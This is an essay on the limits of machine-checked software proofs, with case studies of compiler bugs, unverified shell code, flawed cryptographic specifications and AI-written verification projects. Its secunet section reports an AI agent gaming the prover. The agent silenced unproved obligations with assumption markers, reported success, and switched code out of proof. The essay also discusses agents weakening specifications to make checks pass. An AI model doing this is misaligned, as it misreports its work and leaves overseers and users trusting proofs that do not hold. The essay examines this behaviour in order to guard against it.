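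Eleven years later, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* again found no bugs in the proved parts. Most of the bugs it did report were in the last step, where unproved OCaml code expands a few compound instructions and prints the assembly text. CompCert had printed some instructions for a·b + c with their operands in the wrong order. On four processor architectures, it could also generate wrong code for copying a block of memory, because it checked incorrectly whether two registers were the same. These errors are easy to overlook because they occur only with rare instructions or certain choices of registers.

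The same study found no bugs caused by Rocq's extraction or by the axioms that connect CompCert to OCaml code. It suggests that researchers have put too much effort into removing extraction from the TCB and too little into checking the final assembly step against real machines. CompCert is only one project, but this supports testing the last stages of a compiler before replacing a mature extractor.

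Developers have since found errors in the models as well as the code. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) corrected two mistakes in the formal descriptions of PowerPC and x86 processors. The compiler's output had been right, but it "was proved correct against the wrong specification". AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) fixes front-end errors in the handling of `switch` statements and in some compile-time arithmetic.

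The unproved part can also shrink. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes control software for nuclear power stations that is compiled with CompCert. Engineers draw the control logic as diagrams, and a generator turns the diagrams into C code full of small memory copies. CompCert compiled these copies poorly, and its developers were reluctant to optimise them because the code that expands them had no proof. Berard and Kreckel wrote a proved replacement for that code in a fork of CompCert. The replacement allows faster code and removes from the TCB a step of the kind that had failed on four architectures.

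AI may reduce the effort such work takes. The port of CompCert to Lean is one example, and *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) presents another, a verified compiler called Axon that was developed with Claude Code.

### Down to the processor

CompCert outputs assembly text and relies on an ordinary assembler and linker, usually those of GCC or LLVM. CakeML produces machine code directly. Blazy (2025) notes that it is also bootstrapped, meaning that its developers used the verified compiler to compile itself. The CakeML compiler that people run therefore doesn't depend on an unverified compiler such as OCaml's.

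In 2019, researchers on the project built Silver, a small processor for CakeML programs. They described its circuits in HOL and proved that the circuits implement the instructions the compiler emits. A tool then translated the circuits into Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, and produced a proof of each translation. Together, these theorems connect a source program to the circuits that run it, without relying on a trusted compiler or processor manual. The researchers ran programs on Silver using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

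Users of Silver still have to trust the model of Verilog, the commercial tools that turn Verilog into a chip configuration, and the board. Hardware tools have bugs too. Chip companies approve designs partly by relying on commercial programs that check whether a circuit matches its specification, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports soundness bugs in such programs. Silver is far too slow to replace a server's processor, so for now it mainly shows that the chain of proofs can extend to a processor.

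Another approach is to skip the compiler. zkSecurity describes having AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly and prove it correct in Lean. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports a less successful attempt to prove fast assembly equivalent to Lean functions, using a Lean model of 64-bit ARM processors, and then run the assembly instead. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several AI models could get it to scale. The proofs about xv6 and the Signal protocol, described earlier, suggest that this is not a general limit on what agents can do.

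### Memory and stack depth

Even a complete chain of proofs covers only what its definition of behaviour includes. CompCert's model of memory is infinite, so a request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, CompCert could delete a program's check for a failed request and the proof would still hold, though no existing optimisation is known to do this. CakeML's theorem allows the compiled program to stop early when it runs out of memory. This is more realistic, but a compiled program that always stopped immediately would also satisfy the theorem. Ruling that out for a particular program requires a separate proof about how much memory it needs.

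The stack, where a program keeps track of unfinished function calls, can also run out. Suppose the decoder copies a message with a recursive function that calls itself once per byte, and each call takes 64 bytes of stack. A stack of 8 megabytes, a common default on Linux, has room for 131,072 calls. A message of 132,000 bytes would crash the server, although the theorem covers messages of up to four billion bytes. Lean's runtime detects the overflow and stops the program with the message "Stack overflow detected. Aborting.", as a fix by Christiansen (2024) shows. Inspecting the source isn't enough to predict the crash, because many compilers turn some recursive functions into loops that need no extra stack.

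Safety engineers often avoid the problem by restricting the language. The nuclear standards that apply to Berard and Kreckel's software forbid recursion and dynamic memory allocation in the most critical functions. Without recursion, a tool can calculate the maximum stack depth by adding up the stack space each function uses along the deepest chain of calls.

In Lean, a small edit can also change how much copying a program does, because Lean copies an array before changing it if anything else refers to it. ImperialViolet warns that a minor change can leave a second reference somewhere inconspicuous and ruin performance, and Lean doesn't help the programmer notice. If a loop that changes each byte of a one-megabyte array creates such a reference on every pass, it copies a megabyte a million times, or about a terabyte in total. As with the slow assignment program, theorems about results can't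 rule out this slowdown, but timing the program on large inputs usually exposes it.

### Running time that depends on a secret

In cryptographic code, timing affects security as well as speed. Suppose the server accepts a message only if it carries the right 16-byte authentication tag, which only someone with a secret key can compute. The obvious way to compare two tags stops at the first byte that differs. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer to reject, and move on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, each repeated to average out noise, whereas guessing the whole tag at once could take 2¹²⁸ guesses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

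Constant-time code avoids this by doing the same work whatever the secret is. For tags a and b, the server computes

d = (a₁ ⊕ b₁) | (a₂ ⊕ b₂) | … | (a₁₆ ⊕ b₁₆)

and accepts the message if d = 0. Here ⊕ marks the bits in which two bytes differ, and | collects the marks. The calculation always reads all 16 bytes.

A theorem about results can't tell the two methods apart, and the compiler doesn't have to preserve the difference either. Once d is not zero, nothing later can make it zero again, so an optimiser may stop early without changing the result. A more common problem is code that picks one of two values using only bit operations:

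r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)

If mask is all ones or all zeros, this means "x if the secret bit is set, otherwise y". A compiler that recognises the pattern may replace it with a conditional jump, whose timing can reveal the bit. CompCert's theorem as stated above would also permit this, because its definition of behaviour excludes timing.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, confirms that compilers can turn constant-time source code into branching code. Cryspen tries to prevent this in libcrux through careful coding, but offers no formal guarantee for the compiled program. Bhargavan mentions Jasmin and Vale, which work at the assembly level and can rule out certain leaks of this kind. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of an AI that rewrites a security library and introduces a branch on key bits, and argues that a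 proof of constant-time behaviour would catch the branch at once. That holds only if the proof covers the compiled code or the compiler is known to preserve constant-time behaviour.

Without such a proof, developers can test the finished binary. One method uses Valgrind, which reports when a program's decisions depend on uninitialised memory. The tester marks the secret key as uninitialised, and Valgrind reports each branch or memory address that depends on the key. This method, popularised by ctgrind, gives precise locations, but only for code that runs during the test.

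The tool dudect measures time directly. It runs a function many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs, then compares the average times m₁ and m₂ using

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. A value of t beyond about 4.5 in either direction is strong evidence of a leak. Suppose the averages differ by two processor cycles and both standard deviations are 50. With 10,000 runs of each kind, t is about 2.8 and the leak goes unnoticed. With 100,000 it is about 8.9. A clean result therefore means only that any leak was too small to show up in that many runs, on that processor and with those inputs. The test has to be repeated whenever the compiler, its flags or the target processor changes.

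## The unverified shell that touches the world

The fifth condition is that the shell satisfies the core's assumptions. In the two studies described below, most of the bugs in verified systems were in unproved code around the core, even though a shell may be only a few hundred lines long and its work looks routine. It opens sockets, reads files and passes the results along.

### Why proofs stop at the system call

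In Rocq or Lean, a function applied to the same argument always returns the same result. Two identical reads from a socket can return different bytes, so `read` can't be an ordinary function in the logic. Developers can still prove a theorem about a program that reads, but they first need a description of what a read may return. That description is a claim about an operating system, a network and the computers at the other end, and no proof checker can confirm it. Most projects therefore keep the core pure and leave the effects to the shell.

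The core still depends on what the shell gives it. Suppose a program performs n operations during a run, and write qᵢ for the i-th request to the outside world and rᵢ for the response. A theorem about the whole system then has this form:

A(q₁, r₁) ∧ … ∧ A(qₙ, rₙ) → S(q₁, r₁, …, qₙ, rₙ)

S is the specification, and A is the contract, the set of conditions that every response must satisfy. The proof checker confirms that A implies S, but not that A holds. If a single response breaks the contract, the theorem no longer applies to that run. In many projects nobody has written A down, and it is only assumed by whoever called the core.

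The developers of the message decoder assumed that each read returns encode(m) for one message m. TCP, the protocol behind most network connections, guarantees less. If a client sends the messages m₁ to mₖ and the server's reads return r₁ to rₙ, then

r₁ ++ … ++ rₙ is a prefix of encode(m₁) ++ … ++ encode(mₖ)

In other words, the bytes arrive in order with none missing, but the cuts between reads can fall anywhere. Suppose the client sends "hello" and then "ok", and the first read returns 00 00 00 05 68 65. As described earlier, decode returns "none" and the server throws those six bytes away. The second read returns everything else:

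6c 6c 6f 00 00 00 02 6f 6b

Now decode takes 6c 6c 6f 00 as the length, which is 1,819,045,632, and returns "none" again. The server has lost "ok" as well, although all its bytes arrived together. Tests on a developer's own machine can easily miss this, because short messages sent within one computer usually arrive whole.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In the founding study of such failures, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. IronFleet is written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar in Rocq. They read the code, disturbed the network and the file system while the servers ran, and checked for bugs known from other systems. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none.

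They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which is the shell together with the libraries and runtime it uses. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications. Several of the shell bugs come down to a contract that the operating system or network never offered:

| What the core relied on | What can really happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A read returns one whole request | It returns whatever has arrived | A Verdi server crashed |
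| Each packet arrives exactly once | UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP, can lose or duplicate packets | Chapar returned stale or inconsistent data |
| A log entry is on disk completely or not at all | A crash can interrupt the write | A Verdi server crashed each time it tried to recover |
| If a file won't open, it doesn't exist | The system may be short of memory for a moment | Verdi restarted as if earlier operations had never happened |

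The bug with duplicated packets shows how a correct algorithm can give a wrong answer. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The failure goes like this:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and, in response, sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first update again. A server applies it again, which changes `key` back to "NA".
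4. Client C reads "Reply" from `key-effect` and "NA" from `key`.

Client C sees a reply to a request that nobody appears to have made. Each update records which updates must come before it, and the server checks that it has applied them. An old update passes this check because the updates it depends on are still in place. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but the shell used UDP. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right that the implication is true, but its left-hand side in the formula above is false.

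Another bug destroyed data on disk. A Verdi server records each operation in a log, and after every 1,000 events it saves a snapshot of its whole state so it can clear the log. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, then delete the old one, then clear the log. Verdi's shell emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those steps lost the state. An administrator can repair a half-written log entry by deleting it, but cannot recover the lost state that way. The proof of the protocol did not rule out this bug because it assumed that a server gets its saved state back after a crash.

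Attackers could exploit some of the bugs. Verdi's shell used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape them inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in an argument. One fix Fonseca and colleagues propose is to put each message's length in front of it, as the decoder's format does.

One of the eleven is a borderline case. Rocq had generated the function at fault from proved code, and the function's result was correct. But the function was recursive, and it overflowed the stack when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. That server could then crash one leader after another until the whole group was down.

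The bugs in the verification tools were worse in one respect, because they made proofs worthless without any visible sign. IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and searched the output for the line that counts errors. If Z3 had crashed, that line still showed no errors, and the crash message came on a later line that the build tool didn't read. IronFleet also came with a copy of Z3 that couldn't start, because its libraries were for a different type of processor. With both faults, the tool accepted any program, including one that asserted "false".

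One of the specification bugs was a missing requirement that IronFleet run each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to turn off its protection against running the same request twice, and the modified code still passed verification. The developers didn't accept that this was a bug, since their definition of correctness did not include that requirement, and they added a comment to make that clear.

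### What the toolkit caught, and how far the numbers reach

Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit called PK to test what the verified code depends on. Three small programs use Verdi's shell without the core and check that messages and logs come through intact. A fuzzer between the program and the operating system duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. Other tests run the verifier on programs it should reject, or disable parts of the code to see whether the code then violates the specification.

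PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, a faulty assertion in one of Chapar's client programs, and a bug that made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. The researchers designed PK around these 16 bugs after finding them, so the result doesn't measure how well it would detect new ones. It does show that fairly simple tests can find most bugs of this kind once somebody thinks to test the contract.

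The share of 11 in 16 is only a rough guide to where bugs occur in verified systems, because the sample is small and all three systems were research prototypes. The count also omits undiscovered bugs, and it may underrepresent faults in compilers or operating systems because the study concentrated on the systems' own source code and specifications.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is more impressive. Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They advise against comparing bug totals between the two groups, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

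Lim and two colleagues at the testing company Antithesis recently tested unverified implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, and also found bugs in every one. Raft has a machine-checked proof, which treats each step a server takes as indivisible. HashiCorp's version handles heartbeats, the short messages that show a leader is still alive, on a separate thread. A heartbeat from a new leader can therefore arrive while the old leader is preparing a log entry and change the term number, which identifies each leader's period in charge. The old leader then sends its entry under the new leader's term number, and different servers carry out different commands at the same position in the log. None of the three systems in the 2017 study used several threads, so they avoided this problem but may have been slower.

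### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined two cryptographic libraries that Cryspen developed, libcrux (discussed earlier) and hpke-rs. The second implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to the owner of a public key. (Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off in June 2026, and some accounts of the libraries use the new name; see *Announcing CE Labs*, Cryspen, 2026.) Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification had not prevented, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

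Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes several of the nine, including an HPKE counter that could wrap around. HPKE encrypts each message with a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. hpke-rs derived it from a message counter stored in 32 bits. The code did test for overflow, but it compared the counter with 2⁹⁶ − 1, which no 32-bit number can reach. After 4,294,967,296 messages, the counter in a release build goes back to zero and the nonces repeat. With the cipher ChaCha20, two messages m₁ and m₂ encrypted with the same key and nonce give

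c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

where s is the stream of bytes that the cipher generates. An attacker who knows one message can work out the other. It takes about 50 days at 1,000 messages per second to get that far, so few users were in danger. But a proof that the encryption function computes the right output for each key, nonce and message would not have prevented this, because every single call is correct. The rule against repeating a nonce is a contract with the caller.

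In another case, a verified AES-GCM decryption function correctly returned an error if someone had tampered with a ciphertext, but the wrapper mishandled the error. The wrapper used `unwrap`, a Rust operation that stops the program when it meets an error, and the correct error handling was commented out on the next line. As a result, one malformed ciphertext could crash the process.

The other four mistakes were in specifications and proofs written in F\*. ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard discussed earlier, saves space by rounding numbers below q = 3,329 to d bits and expanding them again later. The standard defines the expansion as

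Decompress(y) = ⌊(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Adding 2^(d−1), half the denominator, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* shows that the F\* specification always added 1,664 instead, which is right for compression, where the denominator is q. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 when the answer should be 0. The Rust code used the correct formula, so a full check would have failed to prove that it met the specification, but the build accepted the relevant module without checking it.

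The ML-DSA signature standard has a fast version for AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that process many numbers at once. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) reports that the F\* description of multiplication for this version ignored its second argument and returned x · x. The developers had also stated facts about multiplication as axioms, including one that multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits left. That axiom gives 6 for 3 times 2, but the definition gives 9.

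Symbolic Software's conclusion that Z3 would accept incorrect code because of this seems too strong. F\* hides the definition from Z3, and ordinary multiplication satisfies the axioms as Symbolic Software describes them, so a proof that uses only the axioms needn't go wrong. But if a proof revealed the definition to Z3, Z3 would derive 6 = 9 and could then prove anything.

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* paraphrases. The table gives an example of each type from the two libraries.

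| Type of failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a particular processor behaves differently from the model | Two versions of the same code used different byte orders | Some Signal users couldn't decrypt messages |
| Code that calls verified functions leaves out a check | hpke-rs didn't reject an all-zero shared secret | An attacker could make the session keys predictable |
| The specification lacks a rule that users need | The library accepted both forms of an ECDSA signature, (r, s) and (r, n − s) | Anyone could alter a signature without making it invalid, which causes trouble if a system uses signatures as identifiers |
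| Code that joins verified functions contains a slip | A loop in ML-DSA checked the previous row's count instead of the current one | libcrux could accept malformed signatures |
| The specification or proof is wrong | The constant 1,664 | A finished proof would be about the wrong formula |

The first type remains even when AI agents do the verification. The proofs in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* cover the portable version of one library's code, but not the versions that use special processor instructions, which often run instead.

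### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan, then Cryspen's chief scientist, replied on 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings. According to the reply, the guarantees for libcrux cover only its verified modules, and users also have to trust the unverified code, the system libraries, the Rust compiler, hax and F\*. Bhargavan added that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as others do.

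Bhargavan's best evidence is the record of HACL\*, an older library verified in F\*. Its 245,000 lines of F\* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, just over 1 percent of the C and assembly code, are unverified. In nine years of use, including in Firefox and Linux, developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles byte order on untested machines. Bhargavan reports that large verified components remained free of bugs. This fits the 2017 study well, and HACL\* had far more users than the prototypes in that study.

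Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in libcrux, and wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." One bug was in Bhargavan's replacement for an instruction that some ARM processors lack. The replacement produced wrong SHA-3 hashes, and Bhargavan had tested only on machines that had the instruction. The other bug was in a wrapper around HACL\*. Bhargavan did not discuss hpke-rs.

Symbolic Software reported the wrong decompression constant and two other errors the same day. One was a lemma that every result of a function that reads 12-bit numbers fits in one bit, though such numbers range from 0 to 4,095. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but the build skipped "slow" modules like this one unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that changed it. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's account, in which all the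 code must be verified before any change to the library is merged.

The ML-DSA signature check shows how much the word "verified" in that statement can leave unchecked. Twenty-seven ML-DSA modules, mostly arithmetic and encoding, were set to be verified, but the code that decides whether a signature is valid was not among them. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the numbers in a signature can be at most 131,072 in size, and the standard requires a verifier to reject anything from 130,994 up. libcrux used a limit of 262,066, so its size check could never reject a signature. Cryspen fixed this in March and credited the discoverer.

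None of the four specification and proof errors is known to have made the running program compute a wrong result. The errors don't refute Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means Rust code whose proofs F\* has checked. But users couldn't reliably tell which code that was, because the documentation and the build settings disagreed. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a harshly critical blog post by flyingpenguin, puts the share of ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4 percent.

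RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (May 2026) describes a later bug in libcrux's AVX2 version of ML-DSA. An attacker who created a malicious verification key could get libcrux to accept an invalid signature under that key. The advisory rates the severity at 8.2 out of 10. It doesn't state whether the faulty function was in a verified module, which leaves the question open. If the function was in one, the bug would be a counterexample in running code.

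### Making the shell smaller

Developers can move some of the shell's work into the core, starting with parsing, the conversion of raw bytes into structured data. Parsers are good candidates for proof because they are pure functions and receive whatever an attacker sends. When nobody proves or tests them, they can fail in basic ways. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that parsing code in a wrapper around libcrux rejected about 75 percent of valid signatures. Almost any test would have caught the fault, since the chance of such a parser accepting ten random valid signatures in a row is about one in a million.

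Verified parsers already exist for TLS, which secures web connections, and for its certificates. In slides for an OpenSSL Conference talk, Bhargavan names EverParse and Comparse, and estimates that each verified component of TLS took many student-years, with 90 percent of the time spent on memory safety. AI agents have since cut the labour for such proofs. Users of a verified parser must still trust its description of the format and the code that acts on the result. A correctly parsed number can still cause harm, as when an impossible file size crashed lean-zip.

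For the decoder, the most useful change is to give the core the job of putting messages back together. The developers write a function

feed(buffer, chunk) = (messages, buffer′)

It adds the newly arrived bytes to those left over from earlier, returns every complete message, and keeps the rest. When the first piece of "hello" arrives, feed returns no messages and keeps the six bytes. When 6c 6c 6f follows, it returns "hello" and an empty buffer. The theorem to prove is that for all messages within the length limit and all chunks c₁ to cⱼ with

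c₁ ++ … ++ cⱼ = encode(m₁) ++ … ++ encode(mₖ)

feeding in the chunks one at a time, starting from an empty buffer, returns exactly m₁ to mₖ in order. The theorem covers every possible way of cutting up the stream, so a read that returns half a message no longer breaks any contract.

A programmer could also fix the bug by collecting bytes in the shell until a message is complete, as Fonseca and colleagues suggest for Verdi. This is less work but leaves the buffering unproved. With `feed`, the shell only has to pass on each chunk once and in order, and keep a separate buffer for each connection. Those duties are simple enough to review in a few minutes, though a mistake in them would still break the server. The developers should also lower the maximum message length, because a client can announce a message of four billion bytes and make the server store all of it.

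Developers can model reads in the logic instead of hiding them from the core. A suitable model of a socket allows each read to return any number of the waiting bytes, and the developers then prove that the server is correct in every case. A proof of the original loop would fail on the case where a read returns six bytes of "hello". The xv6 project described earlier modelled a processor and its devices in a similar way. IronFleet's developers proved that their messages always fit in a UDP packet, whereas Verdi's servers crashed or stopped responding when a message didn't fit. Fonseca and colleagues found no shell bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems they studied.

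This approach replaces trust in the shell with trust in the model. Chapar modelled a network that neither lost nor repeated packets. SEIO\*, the secure extraction framework described earlier, has no model of the disk. A useful model has to include the failures the real system allows, and someone has to compare it with the system's documentation and behaviour.

Extraction removes the proofs that callers had to supply, but a run-time check at the interface can sometimes restore the protection. Cantina describes a vulnerability in Apple's swift-crypto, an unverified library, that one comparison would have prevented. A C function receives the address of an encapsulated key and always reads 1,120 bytes from there. The Swift wrapper could pass a shorter key, and the function would then read past its end. The C function can't detect this because it doesn't receive the key's length, but the wrapper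 has the length and can reject the key. A verified C function with the same arguments would need the same protection.

Some contracts need extra data before a program can check them. To detect duplicate packets, for example, a server has to number the updates and remember which ones it has applied. Others can't be checked from inside the program at all, such as whether data that a disk reports as written would survive a power cut. A check also has to be correct, cover every path into the core and respond sensibly when it fails. In hpke-rs the overflow check was present but could never stop anything, and in the AES-GCM wrapper an error that should have rejected one message stopped the whole program.

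Extending the proof outward can expose existing bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes one that surfaced when the proofs about a hash function reached the code that returns its output in pieces. The output is stored in eight-byte blocks. Suppose a caller takes three bytes and then asks for 24 more. The code should write the five bytes left in the current block, then two whole blocks, then three bytes of the next. Instead, it wrote the two whole blocks at the start of the caller's buffer, over the five bytes it had just written, and left a five-byte gap.

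The bug can't appear when a caller requests all the output at once, so tests that do only this would pass. ML-KEM and ML-DSA make repeated requests when they generate random-looking numbers, so they could receive wrong bytes. The AI agent working on the proof couldn't complete the case where a request starts partway through a block. It drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

The code left in the shell still needs tests, which are easier to write if the developers state the contract explicitly. Testers can then run the shell without the core and check each condition under lost packets, interrupted writes and failed system calls. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend shells that several projects can share. Each team whose system they studied had written its own, so each had to discover separately that a read may return only part of a message.

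## When one AI system writes the specification, the proof and the code

A sound proof checker gives the same result no matter who wrote the proof. But when one author wrote the specification, the proof and the code, that result is weaker evidence for the first of the five conditions, that the specification captures the intent.

Suppose a customer describes a message format in plain English, and the engineer who writes the decoder mistakenly takes "length" to include the four length bytes. If a colleague read the request correctly and wrote the specification, the proof fails and the two of them go back to the customer. If one AI agent writes everything, it puts the same misreading into the specification, the code and the tests, so they all match and the proof succeeds.

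Let a be the chance that an author makes this mistake. With one author, the proof fails to expose it with probability a. With separate authors for the specification and the code, both have to make it, which happens with probability

a² + ρ·a·(1 − a)

Here ρ is the correlation between the authors' mistakes. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If a is 1 in 20, independent authors both make the mistake 1 time in 400. With a correlation of one half, they both make it about 1 time in 38, which is not much better than a single author's 1 in 20.

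A single author also has more ways to make the proof check pass. If the specification is fixed, the author can change only the code and the proof. An agent that writes all three, and is rewarded when the check passes, can weaken the specification, assume the difficult step or leave the difficult code out of the proof.

### The secunet study

*The Prover Is the Judge*, a July 2026 report by Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet, describes a large project in which agents wrote nearly everything. The collection has 77,700 lines of SPARK. GNATprove, SPARK's verification tool, proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations, which are formulas that must hold for the code to meet its specification. For each module, the agent started from a published standard or a description in English and worked in a loop:

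1. It wrote tests, then an interface with types, preconditions and postconditions.
2. It wrote the code, with the loop invariants and other annotations that the proof needed.
3. It compiled the code and ran the tests and GNATprove.
4. It classified each unproved obligation, for example as a real bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover. Then it tried the cheapest repairs first.

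The agent worked from an instruction file with rules and examples for SPARK proofs, and extended the file after each project. When the automatic provers couldn't prove two facts about ML-KEM and AES, the agent proved them in Isabelle. A human supervisor gave general direction, chose among the agent's proposals, reviewed specifications and watched for attempts to game the checks, but wrote none of the code or proofs. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 during the work, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

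ML-KEM, FrodoKEM (another key-exchange scheme) and a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. FrodoKEM took roughly six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version. That is a 40-fold reduction in human time, or about 20-fold including review and building the instruction file. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

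The number of proof obligations is a poor measure of what the proofs established, because an obligation may require only that an array index be in bounds.

| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | What GNATprove showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES and the key exchange X25519; for the rest, little beyond the absence of run-time errors |
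| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Parsers that follow the format; no run-time errors elsewhere |
| TLS and a chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| IKEv2, a protocol for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map, written by a person | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |

Ruling out run-time errors such as overflows, uninitialised reads and out-of-range indexes matters a lot in security software, but it doesn't show that the code computes the right result. For example, a `decode` that always returns "none" has no run-time errors. None of the post-quantum schemes has a proof that it computes the right function, and none of the protocols has a proof of security.

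### What got past the prover

The SSH code contained a plain misreading of the standard. After the two sides of a connection agree on a secret K, each derives its encryption keys by hashing K with three other values: a hash H of the exchange, a letter X that differs for each key, and a session identifier. The agent put two of them in the wrong order:

Standard: HASH(K ++ H ++ X ++ session_id)
Agent: HASH(K ++ X ++ H ++ session_id)

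GNATprove proved every obligation, since none of them concerned the order. The opening handshake also worked, because it depends only on H. The mistake showed up when the agent's program wrongly decrypted the first encrypted packet it exchanged with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. A proof of functional correctness wouldn't have caught the mistake if the agent had copied the wrong order into the specification.

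FrodoKEM's encoder packs a message into a table of numbers, and the number of message bits per entry depends on the parameter set. The agent's code always packed two, which is right only for the smallest set. GNATprove again reported no problems, and the code passed the known-answer tests for the smallest set, which compare its output with published correct values. The tests for the larger sets exposed the fault.

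The agent also bypassed proof in two ways to pass verification. While working on ML-KEM, it couldn't prove some obligations, so it silenced them with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's assumption marker, and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the instruction file. Later the agent marked code in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes the code from proof altogether. Philipp didn't add an automatic ban on that setting because code that handles sockets needs it, so the instruction file and human review remained the only safeguards.

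The agent's own tests caught none of these four problems, as far as *The Prover Is the Judge* describes them. The two coding errors came to light in tests against OpenSSH and the published test values, which other people had produced from the same standards. Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into its code and its tests, so that the tests pass, and acknowledges that nobody separately audited the tests the agents generated. The study can't show how many misreadings survived, since it lists only those that somebody noticed.

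### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An attempt is honest if its goal is a valid proof. It may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as an option that turns off the kernel's checks. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual explicitly counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

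This classification makes sense without any claim about the agent's motives. People who make honest mistakes have no reason to prefer the ones that a checker misses, so the checker catches most of them. An agent that keeps trying variations until the check passes will stop at the first one that does, which may pass only because of a flaw in the check. The recipient usually can't tell whether an error was an honest mistake or came from this kind of search. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp's second project, also found that the data on its own agents didn't separate honest error from gaming, so its design had to guard against both.

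Lean's weaker checks all rely on some honesty from the author, so the recipient of an unreviewed AI proof should skip them and use comparator with an external checker turned on. The manual's advice to keep comparator for high-risk cases fits awkwardly with calling every unreviewed AI proof malicious. Reserving it for those cases also gains little, because comparator runs automatically once somebody has written the theorem in a separate file.

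Someone other than the agent has to write or review the file that states the theorem. If the agent misreads "length" and also supplies the theorem, comparator will confirm only that the agent proved a theorem based on that misreading.

### Does a second AI reviewer help?

Another model can review the specification, and the Vero benchmark provides a rare measurement of how much that adds. Two AI agents searched its specifications for defects that they could prove. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common, for a total of 38 distinct defects. Ye and colleagues conclude that a second auditor adds little, since Codex found only five defects that Claude had missed.

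The overlap also allows an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here, Claude had found 25 of Codex's 30 defects, or five in six. If it found five in six of all defects, then its 33 finds imply a total of

N ≈ 33 × 30 / 25 = 39.6

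That estimate leaves fewer than two defects undiscovered, but the formula assumes that the auditors' successes are independent. If the auditors tend to notice and overlook the same defects, their findings overlap more than they would under independence. The overlap is in the denominator, so the estimate is too low.

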